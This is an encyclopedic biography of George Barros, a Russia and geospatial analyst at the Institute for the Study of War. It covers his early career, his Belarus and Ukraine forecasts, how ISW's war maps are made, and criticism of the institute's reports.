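# George Barros: career as a Russia and geospatial analyst at the Institute for the Study of War

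## Education, work in Congress and early writing, to 2019

George Barros is an American analyst of Russia and Ukraine who has worked since 2019 at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. He is best known for his team's maps of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The New York Times, The Guardian and the Financial Times have republished them, according to his ISW staff biography, *George Barros*. By September 2026 his title was Director of Innovation and Open Source Tradecraft.

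### The institute and its methods

Kimberly Kagan, a military historian, founded ISW in 2007. It is a non-profit that publishes research on current wars, at first mainly those in Iraq and Afghanistan and later those in Syria and Ukraine. It relies on donations, and its donors have included defence contractors such as General Dynamics.

Critics often call ISW "hawkish", meaning readier than most to favour military force, or "neoconservative", meaning that it wants the United States to use its power, including armed force, to protect and spread democracy. Kagan publicly supported the 2007 "surge" of additional American troops into Iraq, a policy closely associated with neoconservatism. LittleSis, a watchdog database of ties between powerful people and organisations, describes the institute as "supporting long-term U.S. military intervention abroad" in *Elizabeth O'Bagy*, a profile of a former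 ISW analyst, but gives no argument for that description.

ISW's research is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is analysis built only on publicly available material, such as social media posts, official statements and commercial satellite images. Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is analysis of where things are and how they move, using images, maps and location data. A commercial satellite image of a newly dug trench line is material for both, but a photograph from a military spy satellite is material only for GEOINT because the public cannot see it. Barros later became known for work that combines the two fields. *George Barros*, an older version of his ISW biography, describes his geospatial work as adding mapping and remote sensing to the institute's open-source methods. Remote sensing means collecting data about the ground from a distance, for example by satellite camera, radar or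 heat sensor.

### Degree

Barros studied at the College of William & Mary, a public university in Virginia. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he earned a bachelor's degree with honors in international relations and global studies, specialising in Russia and the post-Soviet region. The university invited him back to speak at its homecoming weekend in October 2022, and its announcement, *Russian and Post Soviet Studies Homecoming Speaker, George Barros '19* (2022), places him in the class of 2019.

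Barros's degree was in politics and regional studies, not cartography or image analysis, but he was already leading ISW's geospatial team when he gave that talk.

### The job in Congress

Before joining the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), Barros worked in the House of Representatives. ISW says he advised a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on Ukraine and Russia, but does not name the member or give dates. Providence and Euromaidan Press, which published his early articles, each have a short author biography titled *George Barros*. Both describe his employer as a former member of Congress who had served on the Subcommittee on Europe, Eurasia, and Emerging Threats.

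That subcommittee handled the Foreign Affairs Committee's work on Europe and much of the former Soviet Union. On 29 July 2014, it held a joint hearing with the subcommittee on terrorism about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile had brought down over eastern Ukraine twelve days earlier, killing all 298 people aboard.

Barros probably advised a congressman before he graduated, although the ISW biography can be read as placing the job between his graduation and his move to the think tank. By 2019 the subcommittee had a new name, and Kyiv Post's *Congressional hearing seeks ways to stop Russia's war against Ukraine* calls it the Subcommittee on Europe, Eurasia, Energy, and the Environment. The older name is only weak evidence of an earlier date, because a biographer may use the name a body had when the member sat on it. The better evidence is a biography that Razom, a Ukrainian-American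 advocacy group, published with a policy report in early 2017. It already described the job in the past tense and the congressman as a former member. Barros therefore did the work as an undergraduate or before college.

Pay records suggest that Barros worked for Steve Stockman, a Texas Republican. LegiStorm, which publishes the salaries of congressional staff, lists a "George W. Barros" as a staff assistant in Stockman's office from 1 September to 31 December 2014 (*Former Rep. Steve Stockman (R-Texas, 36th)*). Stockman fits the description in the biographies. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' hearing record, *The Shootdown of Malaysian Flight 17 and the Escalating Crisis in Ukraine* (2014), lists him as a member of both the full committee and the subcommittee. He had also left Congress by the time Razom published. According to Ballotpedia's *Steve Stockman*, he represented the district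 from 2013 to 2015, after giving up the seat to run for the Senate and losing the primary to John Cornyn. The other eleven members on the subcommittee's July 2014 list were all still in the House in February 2017.

This makes it likely that the staff assistant and the later ISW analyst are the same man, but that is an inference. No biography mentions Stockman or gives a middle initial to compare with the "W." in the pay record. LegiStorm also warns that it has found errors in both the official records and its own transcriptions.

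If the match is right, the job lasted four months and ended when Stockman's term did. A member of the class of 2019 on an ordinary four-year course would have started college in 2015, so Barros would have held the post the year before. A staff assistant usually has the most junior paid position in a congressional office and spends much of the day answering phones and receiving visitors, while "adviser" suggests a more senior role. Both descriptions can be accurate, since small offices often assign a subject to whoever knows it, regardless of payroll title.

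### Razom and the Ukraine Freedom Support Act

Barros's next documented work was on a report for Razom about American policy toward Ukraine. Razom (2017) announced in a press release that it would launch the report on Capitol Hill on 23 February 2017. Mykola Murskyj, then a graduate student at Harvard's Kennedy School, led the project, and Barros was one of seven people on the production team. Razom described the group as young policy professionals and graduate students, though Barros would have been in about his second year at William & Mary.

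The finished work, Razom's *U.S. Policy on Ukraine*, has two parts. The first is a primer on the Maidan protests of 2013 and 2014, the war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine and American policy up to that point. For the second, the team asked Ukrainian and American specialists to write on issues including corruption, energy, the courts and humanitarian need. Razom presents the primer as the team's joint work, so none of its chapters can safely be attributed to Barros alone.

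Razom's *Meet the Report Production Team*, from the same project, credits him with "a large role in securing the passage of the Ukraine Freedom Support Act" in 2014. Foreign Policy magazine gave his age as 26 in 2023, so he would have been 17 or 18 when the act passed.

The act was Congress's main legislative response that year to Russia's seizure of Crimea and its support for armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. It began as S. 2828, a Senate bill by Robert Menendez and Bob Corker, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved in September. Marcy Kaptur of Ohio introduced a House companion, H.R. 5782, on 2 December. According to the summary reproduced in LegiScan's *US HB5782*, the House version directed the president to impose sanctions on Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, and on anyone making a significant investment in certain Russian oil projects. It also allowed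 him to give Ukraine weapons and military training.

H.R. 5782 died in committee, and H.R. 5859 was enacted instead. ProPublica's *H.R.5859* shows that it was introduced on 11 December. Its sponsors were Kaptur and Jim Gerlach of Pennsylvania, and its text was identical to the version of S. 2828 that the Senate had just passed, according to Maidan Translations' *Ukraine Freedom Support Act of 2014 (full text)* (2014), a blog post from that week. The Ukrainian World Congress' *UWC calls on the President of the United States to sign* (2014) records that both chambers passed it by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but can be stopped by a single objection. It became law on 18 December.

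The Office of Rep. Sander Levin's *Levin, Colleagues Introduce Ukraine Freedom Support Act of 2014* (2014) lists Stockman among the original cosponsors of H.R. 5782, in a group of eleven members from both parties. The "George W. Barros" in the pay records worked in Stockman's office from the month of the Senate committee's approval until after the law took effect. A junior aide with a strong interest in Ukraine could plausibly have urged Stockman to sign on, or lobbied other offices to do the same.

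The claim that Barros played a large role in the act's passage is much harder to support. The text came from the Senate, the House bill that Stockman cosponsored was not the one that passed, and by the end H.R. 5782 had 23 sponsors, each with a staff. Razom does not say what Barros did, or whether he did it as a congressional aide or an outside campaigner, and people tend to supply their own team biographies. Neither Levin's announcement nor the Ukrainian World Congress's statement mentions him, though press releases about bills seldom mention aides. It is believable that he worked on the act, but Razom is the only source for the size of his role.

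### Articles for Providence and Euromaidan Press

Razom introduced Barros in 2017 as a "Ukrainian issues activist". Euromaidan Press, an English-language news site that grew out of the Maidan protests, described him as a specialist on Ukraine and Russia and credits him with two posts. Providence, an American magazine on Christianity and foreign policy, calls him an analyst in a biography that dates from 2019 or later, since it mentions his degree.

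Providence published ten of his articles, the fullest evidence of what he was working on before and around his move to ISW. The earliest appear to be two pieces on *Bitter Harvest*, a feature film about the Holodomor, the famine of 1932 and 1933 that killed millions in Soviet Ukraine. The film reached American cinemas in February 2017, the same month as the Razom launch. One piece recommended it as a portrayal of the famine, and the other discussed its weaknesses as history. Later articles covered Volodymyr Zelensky's inauguration as president of Ukraine in May 2019 and the idea of a "Russian God" in Dostoevsky. He also reviewed *Holy Rus'*, John Burgess's account of living among Orthodox believers in Russia. Much of the list concerns religion, as one would expect from the magazine.

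Barros's article of 8 July 2019 comes closest to his later work at ISW. In it, he argued that the West overestimated Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian philosopher whose writings call for a Eurasian empire led by Moscow and whom some Western commentators had described as the mind behind Vladimir Putin's foreign policy. According to Providence's summary, Barros asked those who believed in "Dugin the mastermind" for evidence, and asked them to consider how effective Dugin was at influencing the Kremlin elite.

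The dispute is about what would count as influence. Showing that Dugin influenced the Kremlin would require some evidence that his ideas reached the people who made the decisions and changed what they did. The mastermind theory appeals mainly because Russia later followed, in part, policies he had long advocated, but a government can adopt a policy for its own reasons while an outside writer recommends the same thing. In December 2022 Providence ran an essay by Mark R. Royce that ranked Dugin as perhaps the most formidable theoretical opponent of Western liberalism since Lenin. That judgment concerns his standing as a thinker and doesn't answer Barros's question about his influence on the Kremlin.

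The article on religious minorities has a narrower focus on believers in the parts of eastern Ukraine that Russian-backed forces had held since 2014. Barros argued that specialists had discussed other aspects of the war at length, including the annexation of Crimea, the destruction of Flight 17 and the creation of a self-governing Ukrainian Orthodox Church, but had largely ignored the plight of these minorities. His Providence author page gives no date for the article, but it can't be earlier than January 2019, when the church gained its independence. The page seems to run from newest to oldest, with this article at the top, well above the one on Dugin, so it probably appeared in the second half of 2019 or later, around the time he started at ISW or afterward.

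## Analyst of Russia and Belarus at ISW, 2019 to early 2022

ISW does not appear to have published the date Barros joined, but he was working there by 8 November 2019, when it released *The Kremlin's Inroads After the Africa Summit*, by Nataliya Bugayova, Mason Clark and colleagues. This is the earliest ISW publication known to carry his name. It updated an August 2019 study whose two authors did not include him. He may have joined between the two, although junior researchers often contribute for a while before they get a byline.

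Barros was the last of six authors on the November paper, which reviewed the deals Russia had made with African governments around a summit in Sochi that October. It covered military cooperation, media, nuclear energy and natural resources, and the authors estimated some of the figures themselves. For example, Nigeria had ordered twelve attack helicopters at an undisclosed price, so they used a reported price of $38 million per helicopter and put the deal at about $400 million, although twelve helicopters at that price would cost $456 million.

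### The report on Russian state media

In January 2020 Barros and Bugayova, who then led ISW's Russia team, published *The Kremlin's Expanding Media Conglomerate*. He appears as a "Russia researcher" on a podcast page for the report, *Russia's Global Media Influence* (2020).

Bugayova and Barros counted at least 50 media cooperation agreements that Russia had signed in five years. Under most of them, a Russian state outlet such as the broadcaster RT or the news agency Sputnik shared material with a local partner. Some also provided training for journalists, and a few were agreements between governments.

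Their appendix lists the agreements by year and country. It has 54 entries, and the yearly number rises from five for 2015 to 19 for 2019. They include a deal with the Egyptian newspaper Al-Ahram, whose website ran translated Sputnik and RT stories next to agency reports, and one with the Chinese company Huawei on technology for distributing media content. Some entries are not signed agreements between two outlets, such as an exchange of letters of intent with an Indian television channel and a plan for a "fact-checking" platform that Sputnik persuaded the BRICS group of countries to endorse.

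Each entry has an endnote. The report's sources include Russian government documents, Sputnik's own announcements, Reuters, Radio Free Europe and the Lithuanian broadcasting regulator. Relying on Sputnik for news of its own successes risks exaggeration, and the report allowed for this in places. It said that Sputnik "reported" signing an agreement with Japan's Kyodo News, then added that Kyodo's website had a library of Sputnik images. It listed a 2019 deal with Mexico's state news agency as a possible setback after the Russian embassy in Mexico deleted its statement about the deal.

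They concluded that the Kremlin had begun a distinct campaign around 2015, while it was revising its official doctrine on information security. They thought partnerships and training would help Russian narratives survive in a country even if its government expelled RT or Sputnik. They also thought that Moscow wanted its outlets to compete with news agencies such as Reuters, and that media deals often came as part of larger packages. The list is good evidence that Russia was seeking partners widely, but weaker evidence of the motives, which they mostly marked as "likely". It doesn't establish how many stories the partners ran or whether anyone believed them. Barros had raised a similar problem a few months earlier, when he asked for evidence that Dugin influenced the Kremlin.

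The appendix also lists setbacks in nine countries under "Withdrawn Deals", though several had nothing to do with a cooperation agreement. Sputnik's Estonian office closed on 1 January 2020 after staff resigned, saying police had threatened them with prosecution. Lithuania deported a Sputnik editor, Latvia suspended nine television channels and a Bolivian operator dropped RT. Slovakia's public news agency did withdraw from an agreement, a day after signing it, but the report's main text dates this to 2016 and the appendix to March 2017. Argentina's government almost removed RT from cable in June 2016 but signed an expanded agreement with it a month later. Bugayova and Barros judged that the campaign had the most momentum outside the West.

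### Daily coverage of Belarus

Mass protests broke out in Belarus in August 2020 after Alexander Lukashenko, its president since 1994, manipulated an election to stay in power. ISW treated the crisis largely as a question about Russia. Moscow had long pressed Lukashenko for deeper integration through the Union State, a loose political union of the two countries, and he now needed Moscow's help. ISW's index of its *Belarus Warning Updates* lists 26 items from 14 to 31 August.

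Barros and Clark wrote some of the updates together and others separately. The update of 24 August 2020, on the arrest of strike leaders and opposition figures, carries only Barros's name, and the update of 6 September, on violence against protesters, carries only Clark's.

Their joint update of 31 August shows how they worked. They used flight-tracking websites to follow a passenger jet belonging to Russia's emergencies ministry, which reached Minsk at 1:33 a.m. on 30 August and left about an hour later. Barros and Clark wrote that they could not confirm who or what was on board, but pointed to two earlier visits by a plane of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Russian media workers had appeared in Belarus the day after one visit, and the day after the other, Putin had announced a police reserve for use there. They concluded that Russia was probably using the flights to bring in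 key personnel. Two coincidences in such an eventful fortnight are weak evidence for that, especially as the 30 August jet belonged to a different agency.

Other parts of the update drew on public statements. NEXTA, a Poland-based Telegram channel that did much to organise the protests, had called on teachers and students to strike. Barros and Clark thought the call was unlikely to persuade most families at a day's notice. They also quoted a Russian state television host who had begun to argue for intervention, and compared his arguments with those Moscow used to justify intervening in Ukraine in 2014. When the Russian foreign ministry accused an Estonian politician of calling for NATO to intervene, they checked his Facebook page and found that he had only asked what the European Union and the United States were doing.

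Their reading of the Kremlin's statements was harder to test. Putin's spokesman had said there was no need yet to send the police reserve, which Barros and Clark took as probable cover for preparations to intervene. If calls for intervention and denials that it is needed both count as signs of intervention, Moscow could say little that would count against it. Russia pulled the police reserve back from the border in mid-September. Clark and Barros called that withdrawal "mostly symbolic" in *Russia's Unprecedentedly Expansive Military Exercises in Fall 2020*.

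### Warnings of a Russian deployment

By then ISW was paying more attention to Russian troops. In his update of 24 September, Barros reported that three Russian airborne battalion groups were exercising in western Belarus. He predicted that they would go home on schedule, that fresh troops would arrive in October, and that Russia would have a continuous presence there "within a few months".

In his warning of 26 September, Barros wrote that the Kremlin "may have used" Kavkaz 2020, that year's main Russian military exercise, "in part" to prepare for sending elements of Russia's 20th Combined Arms Army to Belarus. Belarusian soldiers had trained with part of that army during the exercise, which took place in southern Russia. The 20th Army normally belonged to the Western Military District, the command closest to Belarus.

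He included evidence against his own suspicion. Units from other districts had taken part in these annual exercises before, and nothing indicated which parts of the 20th Army were involved. In support of it, the army appeared to have begun the final stage of a readiness check that day, and two of its regiments were based about 30 miles from the Belarusian border. But it also had regiments near Ukraine's northern border, so its training could have had other purposes. Kyiv Post reprinted the update as an opinion article titled *Kremlin might be preparing for a military deployment to Belarus*, which omitted his qualifier "in part" from the headline.

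The deployment apparently did not take place that autumn. In an update of 2 October, Barros interpreted the Western Military District's training as preparation for Unbreakable Brotherhood, an exercise in Belarus by the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization. Only about 140 of the some 900 participants in that mid-October exercise were Russian, according to ISW's update of 6 November, compared with about 1,000 Russian airborne troops in September. TASS (2020), a Russian state news agency, reported that troops from the Central Military District were there. A small group from the 20th Army could also have taken part, but this would still fall far short of the deployment Barros had in mind. Barros had claimed only that Russia might have been preparing for a deployment, so the outcome doesn't strictly refute him. His prediction of fresh troops in October came true on a small scale.

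Barros sometimes published ideas that he thought improbable. On 29 October Lukashenko said that a strike at a chemical plant in Grodno could lead to an explosion and kill thousands. In his update that day, Barros suggested that Russia's foreign intelligence chief, who had recently visited Minsk, might have "warned" Lukashenko of a supposed terrorist plot in order to extract concessions from him. Barros acknowledged that there was no evidence the two men had discussed a plot, and called the idea a "low-probability hypothesis". He published it because an explosion or a Russian intervention would cause a grave crisis.

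### The forecast for 2021

On 18 December 2020 Barros published a long forecast, which Kyiv Post reprinted as *Putin will increase pressure on Lukashenko to integrate Belarus in 2021*. He organized it around a "most likely" and a "most dangerous" course of action, a format military planners use to distinguish an expected outcome from a severe but less probable one.

In the most likely case, Lukashenko would stay in power through 2021, the protests would lose momentum and Belarus would remain sovereign in practice despite Russian pressure. In the most dangerous case, Putin would station conventional forces in Belarus permanently, which Barros thought would end its sovereignty in practice. Barros now expected Lukashenko to resist a permanent Russian presence, a more cautious view than his September prediction that a continuous one was only months away. The full forecast listed signs to look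 for in each case, such as more Russian exercises in command and logistics or defections from the Belarusian security services.

Svitlana Tikhanouskaya, the main opposition leader, had planned her largest protest yet for 20 December, and Barros doubted that she could draw the crowd she wanted. His colleague Savannah Modesitt later reported that no more than a few thousand people had marched.

The most likely case held through 2021. Lukashenko remained president and Russia did not absorb Belarus. It is less clear whether Putin increased the pressure, as Barros had predicted in his headline. In September 2021, *Moscow-Minsk Ties After 2020*, a memo from the academic network PONARS Eurasia, described relations as "business as usual" and Moscow as acting carefully. That December, *Defending the Union. Zapad-2021*, from the Estonian think tank ICDS, described Minsk as "driven closer into Moscow's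 embrace".

Barros had also predicted that Russia would send far more troops to Belarus for Zapad 2021, a major exercise planned for that September, than it had for the previous Zapad in 2017. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimated that 200,000 troops took part overall, twice as many as in 2017. Much of the exercise took place inside Russia, so the total doesn't show whether he was right about Belarus.

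These advance forecasts are Barros's only known signed work on Zapad 2021. ISW's preview of the exercise, which Kyiv Post carried as *Russia and Belarus begin final preparations for major military drills*, appeared under Clark's name. ISW's Belarus updates had become rare by then, with only six in the first half of 2021. Barros wrote at least two of them. In January he covered simultaneous Russian and Belarusian readiness exercises, and in February he wrote that Russian pressure was a greater danger to Lukashenko than the protests.

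Russian troops moved into Belarus in large numbers in early 2022. On 27 January, Frederick Kagan, Clark, Barros and Kateryna Stepanenko wrote in *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* that this fulfilled a forecast ISW "first made in December 2020". That overstates the earlier forecast. In December 2020 Barros had predicted deployments during 2021, mainly for Zapad, and hadn't mentioned early 2022. He had treated a lasting presence as the dangerous case, not the likely one. But he had pointed out that Kyiv was 95 kilometres from the Belarusian border and that Ukraine was unprepared for a threat from the north. Russian forces advanced on the capital from that direction fourteen months later.

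### The misjudgment about the invasion

As Russia massed troops around Ukraine in late 2021, Barros and four others co-wrote a forecast series for ISW and the Critical Threats Project, a research group at the American Enterprise Institute that Kagan directed. The first part, *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*, subtitled "Strategic Misdirection", questions whether the build-up meant that Putin planned to invade.

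The second, *Putin's Military Options* (2021), includes a biography of Barros that still gives his title as "Researcher". It lists Russian information operations, or organised efforts to shape what an audience believes, among his subjects. The biography doesn't mention maps, and the paper's acknowledgments credit a technology intern with support on geospatial analysis.

In that report the five authors judged an invasion of the parts of Ukraine outside Russian control "very unlikely" that winter, though they could not dismiss it. They argued that it would be Russia's largest and riskiest military operation since the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, that casualties would be heavy, and that even if Russia won, it would have to rebuild and govern the country. They thought Putin was much more likely to send troops to Belarus, and possibly to send them openly into the part of the Donbas that Russia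 already controlled. They advised readers to look for signs that he was preparing to govern conquered territory, rather than judge his intentions by the continuing military deployments.

In the January update, Kagan, Clark, Barros and Stepanenko forecast more firmly that Russia would not attempt a "full mechanized invasion" to take all of Ukraine that winter. They reasoned that a limited attack, perhaps with an air and missile campaign, would divide NATO, while a full invasion might unite it. Russia launched its full-scale invasion four weeks later.

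In 2023, Clark told Amy Mackinnon, for Foreign Policy's *The Washington Whiz Kids Mapping the War in Ukraine*, that he and his colleagues had ruled out an invasion because the Russians "would be moronic to do so". The team had looked at the forces in Belarus and their poor command structure and concluded that those forces could not take Kyiv. Mackinnon judged that the team had been right about Russia's military weaknesses but had failed to account for Putin's determination to subdue Ukraine whatever the consequences.

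Clark's account leaves out part of the reasoning. In January he and his co-authors had written that Russia's preparations could support an invasion that might give Putin control of Kyiv, and much of their case against expecting one was political. Both arguments assumed that Putin would weigh the costs roughly as they did. As a co-author of the December and January forecasts, Barros shares responsibility for them, but it is unclear from either text who wrote the judgment on invasion, and Clark described it as the team's mistake.

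## Mapping the invasion of Ukraine and leading the geospatial team

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, ISW's Russia team consisted of Barros, Clark and Kateryna Stepanenko, who had graduated from college the year before. Clark led work on a quick four-page update that day, according to *The Washington Whiz Kids Mapping the War in Ukraine*, Mackinnon's profile for Foreign Policy. By September 2023, when the profile appeared, an eight-person team was producing the update every day.

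ISW had already given up its January forecast. ISW's *Ukraine Conflict Updates 2022* (2022) shows that the institute began daily updates on 18 February because it expected an attack within days. It thought Russia had enough troops in place for a drive on Kyiv, but was still unsure of the scale of the attack. On 21 February it expected Russia to proceed in phases rather than start with a full-scale invasion.

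Barros, Clark and Stepanenko published their first assessment of the invasion at 3 p.m. Washington time on 24 February. They thought Putin probably wanted to replace Ukraine's government and occupy the country. They covered the fighting at Hostomel, a military airport near Kyiv where Russian airborne troops had landed, up to half an hour before publication. They also admitted that ISW had been wrong to forecast that any offensive would open with a concentrated air and missile campaign, since the actual strikes were short and incomplete. That day they also forecast, wrongly, that Russia would defeat Ukraine's regular forces within days or weeks if Putin was willing to accept the losses.

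### The geospatial team

ISW had mapped wars long before the invasion, including the fighting in Ukraine since 2014. It launched a separate geospatial team in 2022 with money from the Dr. Jack P. London Geospatial Fund, according to ISW's *Geospatial Intelligence*. ISW (2023) explained in a statement on its methodology that the war had required more mapping than before and that the new team would support the analysts who wrote the assessments.

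The month the team started is not public. ISW was expanding its mapping by early June, when it announced an interactive map in an email that Price (2022) reproduced in *Institute For the Study of War (ISW) Launches Interactive Ukraine Map*. ISW still published static images of the front every day, but readers could now zoom in on the interactive map, in some places to individual streets.

Barros took charge of the team between December 2021, when his ISW biography still listed him as a researcher, and 7 October 2022, when William & Mary announced him as Geospatial Intelligence Team Lead. He may have led it from the start, but that is a guess. The team had four people in August 2023.

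Mackinnon called Barros "the man behind the map", and Barros's biography for a March 2023 talk, in the New York Map Society's *Open-Source Maps* (2023), refers to "George's maps". Both phrases are shorthand, since ISW makes the maps with the Critical Threats Project, as the project's *Ukraine Invasion Updates* (2023) shows. ISW's *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* requires anyone who reproduces the maps to credit both organisations.

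Barros also kept writing about the war. He wrote the campaign assessments of 29 and 31 December 2022 with four others, and the map society's announcement lists him as both team lead and Russia analyst. He therefore worked on both mapping and analysis, which ISW describes as separate work.

The team's work went beyond the front line in Ukraine. ISW's *Interactive Map Portfolio* includes a daily map of Gaza, a chart of the Russian army's command structure and a map of attacks by Ukrainian partisans (resistance fighters in occupied areas). The partisan map included only attacks that Ukrainian officials had claimed or discussed and that images, remote sensing or other sources corroborated. ISW warned that this test probably left out most attacks.

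### How the team makes the map

Mackinnon watched the team at work in August 2023. The analysts began at about 8 a.m. by going through more than 100 online sources, including Telegram and Twitter accounts and statements from both armies. By lunchtime they had 41 pages of colour-coded notes. Stepanenko had built a database of Telegram accounts grouped by political leaning, which helped the team judge who was making a claim and why.

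According to its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*, ISW gathers no information from human sources and lists its references in endnotes. It chooses not to map Ukrainian unit positions or forecast what Ukraine will do.

The next task is geolocation, working out where someone took a photo or video by matching it to maps and satellite images. A bend in a river may be enough to identify the place, and the markings on a tank may help show whose it is. The investigative group Bellingcat made the technique well known. By 2023 the front line on ISW's maps was based on thousands of coordinates for Russian and Ukrainian positions, which the team had to keep checking as the armies moved.

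A video shows only what was in front of the camera, so the team compares it with other data. NASA publishes a map of fires detected by satellites. Heavy shelling often starts fires, although farmers burning their fields can produce a similar signal. Commercial satellite photographs can show trenches or destroyed buildings. Radar images look less detailed to the untrained eye, but they can be taken at night and through cloud. None of these sources can reliably show on its own which army holds a village.

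The analysts then have to decide who controls the ground. ISW says it follows American military definitions. *The Grey Zone*, a commentary on front-line maps by delwinstrategy, quotes a US Army manual that defines control as keeping enough physical influence over an area to stop the enemy from using it. The enemy may still be able to shell the area or have a few soldiers hiding there, but its ground forces can't move through it. A village within range of Ukrainian drones can therefore be under Russian control.

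ISW's maps separate control from weaker findings. The press article *Map Shows Russia Making Advancements in Ukraine Despite Military Struggles* described the categories in use in November 2022:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Russian control | ISW judges that Russian forces hold the ground |
| Assessed Russian advance | ISW believes that Russian forces have operated in or attacked the area, but do not fully control it |
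| Claimed Russian control | Someone says that Russia holds the area, but ISW has not confirmed it |

The analysts outlined assessed advances with a broken red border and shaded claimed areas yellow. After sorting the day's evidence, they redrew the borders and published the map with a date and time. A map marked 3 p.m. showed their judgment of the evidence available by then, and the front could already have moved.

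ISW had to adapt these categories when Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. It does not track Ukrainian forces the way it tracks Russian ones, so it mapped the Ukrainian advance using Russian claims that it had seen no evidence against. It labelled this a "claimed limit" and warned that it did not show control of terrain.

ISW asks analysts to give a confidence level in written reports where one applies. Clark told Mackinnon that much of the team's work was a "medium confidence assessment", and joked that the most common sentence in the updates was "ISW cannot independently confirm this report at this time". The maps have no room for such caveats. Their categories convey some of the doubt, but a reader can't tell from them whether the analysts argued for an hour over a particular village. ISW's methodology statement accordingly describes maps as "analytic judgments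 in visual form".

### From a video to the map

Ivanhrad is a small village near Bakhmut, the city in eastern Ukraine that Russia spent the winter of 2022 to 2023 trying to capture. ISW judged that Russian forces had captured Ivanhrad based on footage posted on 6 November 2022 and geolocated to the village. It noted this on its map, with the date of the footage, so readers could see why the village's status had changed.

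Most changes are less clear-cut. On 27 July 2025, footage appeared of a Russian armoured assault near Siversk, a town north of Bakhmut. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2025), which covered reports available by 11:30 that morning in Washington, concluded that Russian forces had "recently advanced" northeast of the town. The Ukrainian brigade involved said it had repelled the assault. Both statements can be true, because attackers may gain ground before the defenders stop them. "Recently" is also a careful choice of word, since a video may be published days after it was filmed.

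ISW is slower to accept claims that lack footage. In December 2025 a Russian general told Putin that his troops had taken all of Siversk. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia claims it captured Siversk and portrays its victory as inevitable* (2025), ISW had seen geolocated footage showing only that Russian troops had probably entered the eastern part, and it treated the claim about the west as unverified. A Ukrainian army spokesman said that fighting continued throughout the town.

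This approach has a built-in delay. If Russian soldiers capture a place and nobody films them, or the footage stays private for a week, ISW's map may still show the old front line. The map may also keep showing an advance that ISW has accepted after an unfilmed counterattack reverses it.

### Who used the maps

News organisations were the most visible users of the maps. Mackinnon named the Wall Street Journal, the BBC, the Washington Post and CNN, and Barros's biography for the map society adds Reuters. Newspapers often used the maps to check or illustrate official statements. In September 2023, for instance, Ukraine's general staff reported unspecified "partial successes" near the southern village of Robotyne. Newsweek could not verify the gains itself, but it cited an ISW map that used geolocated footage to show Ukrainian troops advancing south of the village.

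Mackinnon reported that researchers at the HALO Trust, which clears landmines, had cited ISW's work, as had United Nations aid agencies and NASA Harvest, a programme that studies farming from space. NASA Harvest wanted to know how the war would affect the world's food supply. ISW's *Our Capabilities* gives the example of farmland, where satellites can show which fields farmers have left unharvested and a map of the front line helps explain why. It says that humanitarian groups also use ISW's map data to plan demining, investigate war crimes and assess damage to cultural sites.

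Citing a map is weaker evidence than relying on it. A demining organisation has to survey the ground before it sends anyone in, so ISW's maps could at most help it decide where to survey.

Politicians used the maps too. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, displayed one at a hearing with Secretary of State Antony Blinken. It showed Russian bases within range of weapons the United States had given Ukraine. ISW also says world leaders use its maps, and illustrates this with a June 2022 photograph of a Ukrainian minister showing a map to the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and Romania. The map is captioned only "a wartime map", so it is unclear whether ISW made it.

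### Criticism of the written reports

Some experienced military analysts told Mackinnon that ISW was too optimistic about Ukraine's army. They also thought journalists relied on ISW too heavily, so a mistake by its young team could reappear in many newspapers. They would not let her use their names, and she gave no examples of the optimism they described.

*ISW*, a 2024 article in Responsible Statecraft, made a similar complaint, blaming the institute's daily reports for helping to create and sustain "war optimism" in the West during 2022 and 2023. Responsible Statecraft is the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint.

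A report Barros co-wrote shows why the charge is difficult to settle. On 29 December 2022 he and four colleagues repeated ISW's view that the Russian offensive around Bakhmut might be running out of strength and would probably bring no "operationally significant" gains. Russia captured Bakhmut the following May. A critic could call the forecast clearly optimistic. ISW could answer that the city's fall did not lead to a wider Russian breakthrough, which is roughly what "operationally significant" means. The assessment of 24 February 2022 had erred the other way, by underestimating the Ukrainian army's chances. Two forecasts can't show whether the reports leaned to one side overall, which would take a count of many forecasts and their outcomes.

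Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, objected specifically to an ISW report suggesting that Russia might have staged the May 2023 drone attack on the Kremlin to prepare its people for a larger mobilisation. He wrote that it was "irresponsible to throw these largely baseless theories out there", because ISW knew how people would use them. He said that the media had come to depend on ISW's updates to write the first account of the war.

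ISW published its methodology statement the same month, on 4 May. In it, ISW defends the practice Ruser criticised, without mentioning him or the drones. ISW publishes low-confidence assessments if the subject is important, urgent or risky enough, then revises them as evidence arrives. Barros had worked this way in October 2020, when he published his "low-probability hypothesis" about a terrorist plot in Belarus.

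Clark told Mackinnon that he shared some of the critics' frustration, because journalists often dropped the caveats when they quoted ISW. He said the statement had made clear that nobody should quote the assessments without them, but it only "encourages" readers to include the confidence level. His reply also leaves much of Ruser's objection unanswered, because adding a caveat does little to limit the harm from a bad guess if ISW knows that journalists tend to drop caveats.

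Robert Sharp, a retired vice admiral, once ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US government. He thought the experts' criticisms were probably valid, but he saw value in an organisation that gathers the public evidence and makes it widely available, since most people can't read classified reports.

### Disputes over the maps

In his own reply to Mackinnon, Barros said that his team was trying to produce the best map that the available evidence allowed, not "the perfect map every time". That standard is reasonable, but it excuses only errors caused by missing evidence, not misreading a video or choosing a poor definition of control.

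In the first weeks of the war, Russian columns advanced quickly along many roads, and the front was hard to follow. By August 2023 the front had largely settled in the east and south, and errors in the maps had become smaller. Barros said the team was arguing about hundreds or even tens of metres.

The front later became harder to draw for a different reason. The Kyiv Independent's *Where is Ukraine's front line?* (2025) describes how Ukraine ran short of infantry while Russia began sending soldiers forward in groups of one to three. These groups often walked past the first Ukrainian positions to attack drone crews farther back, so each side could have soldiers behind the other's positions. Some of the Russian soldiers raised a Russian flag for a camera and died soon afterward.

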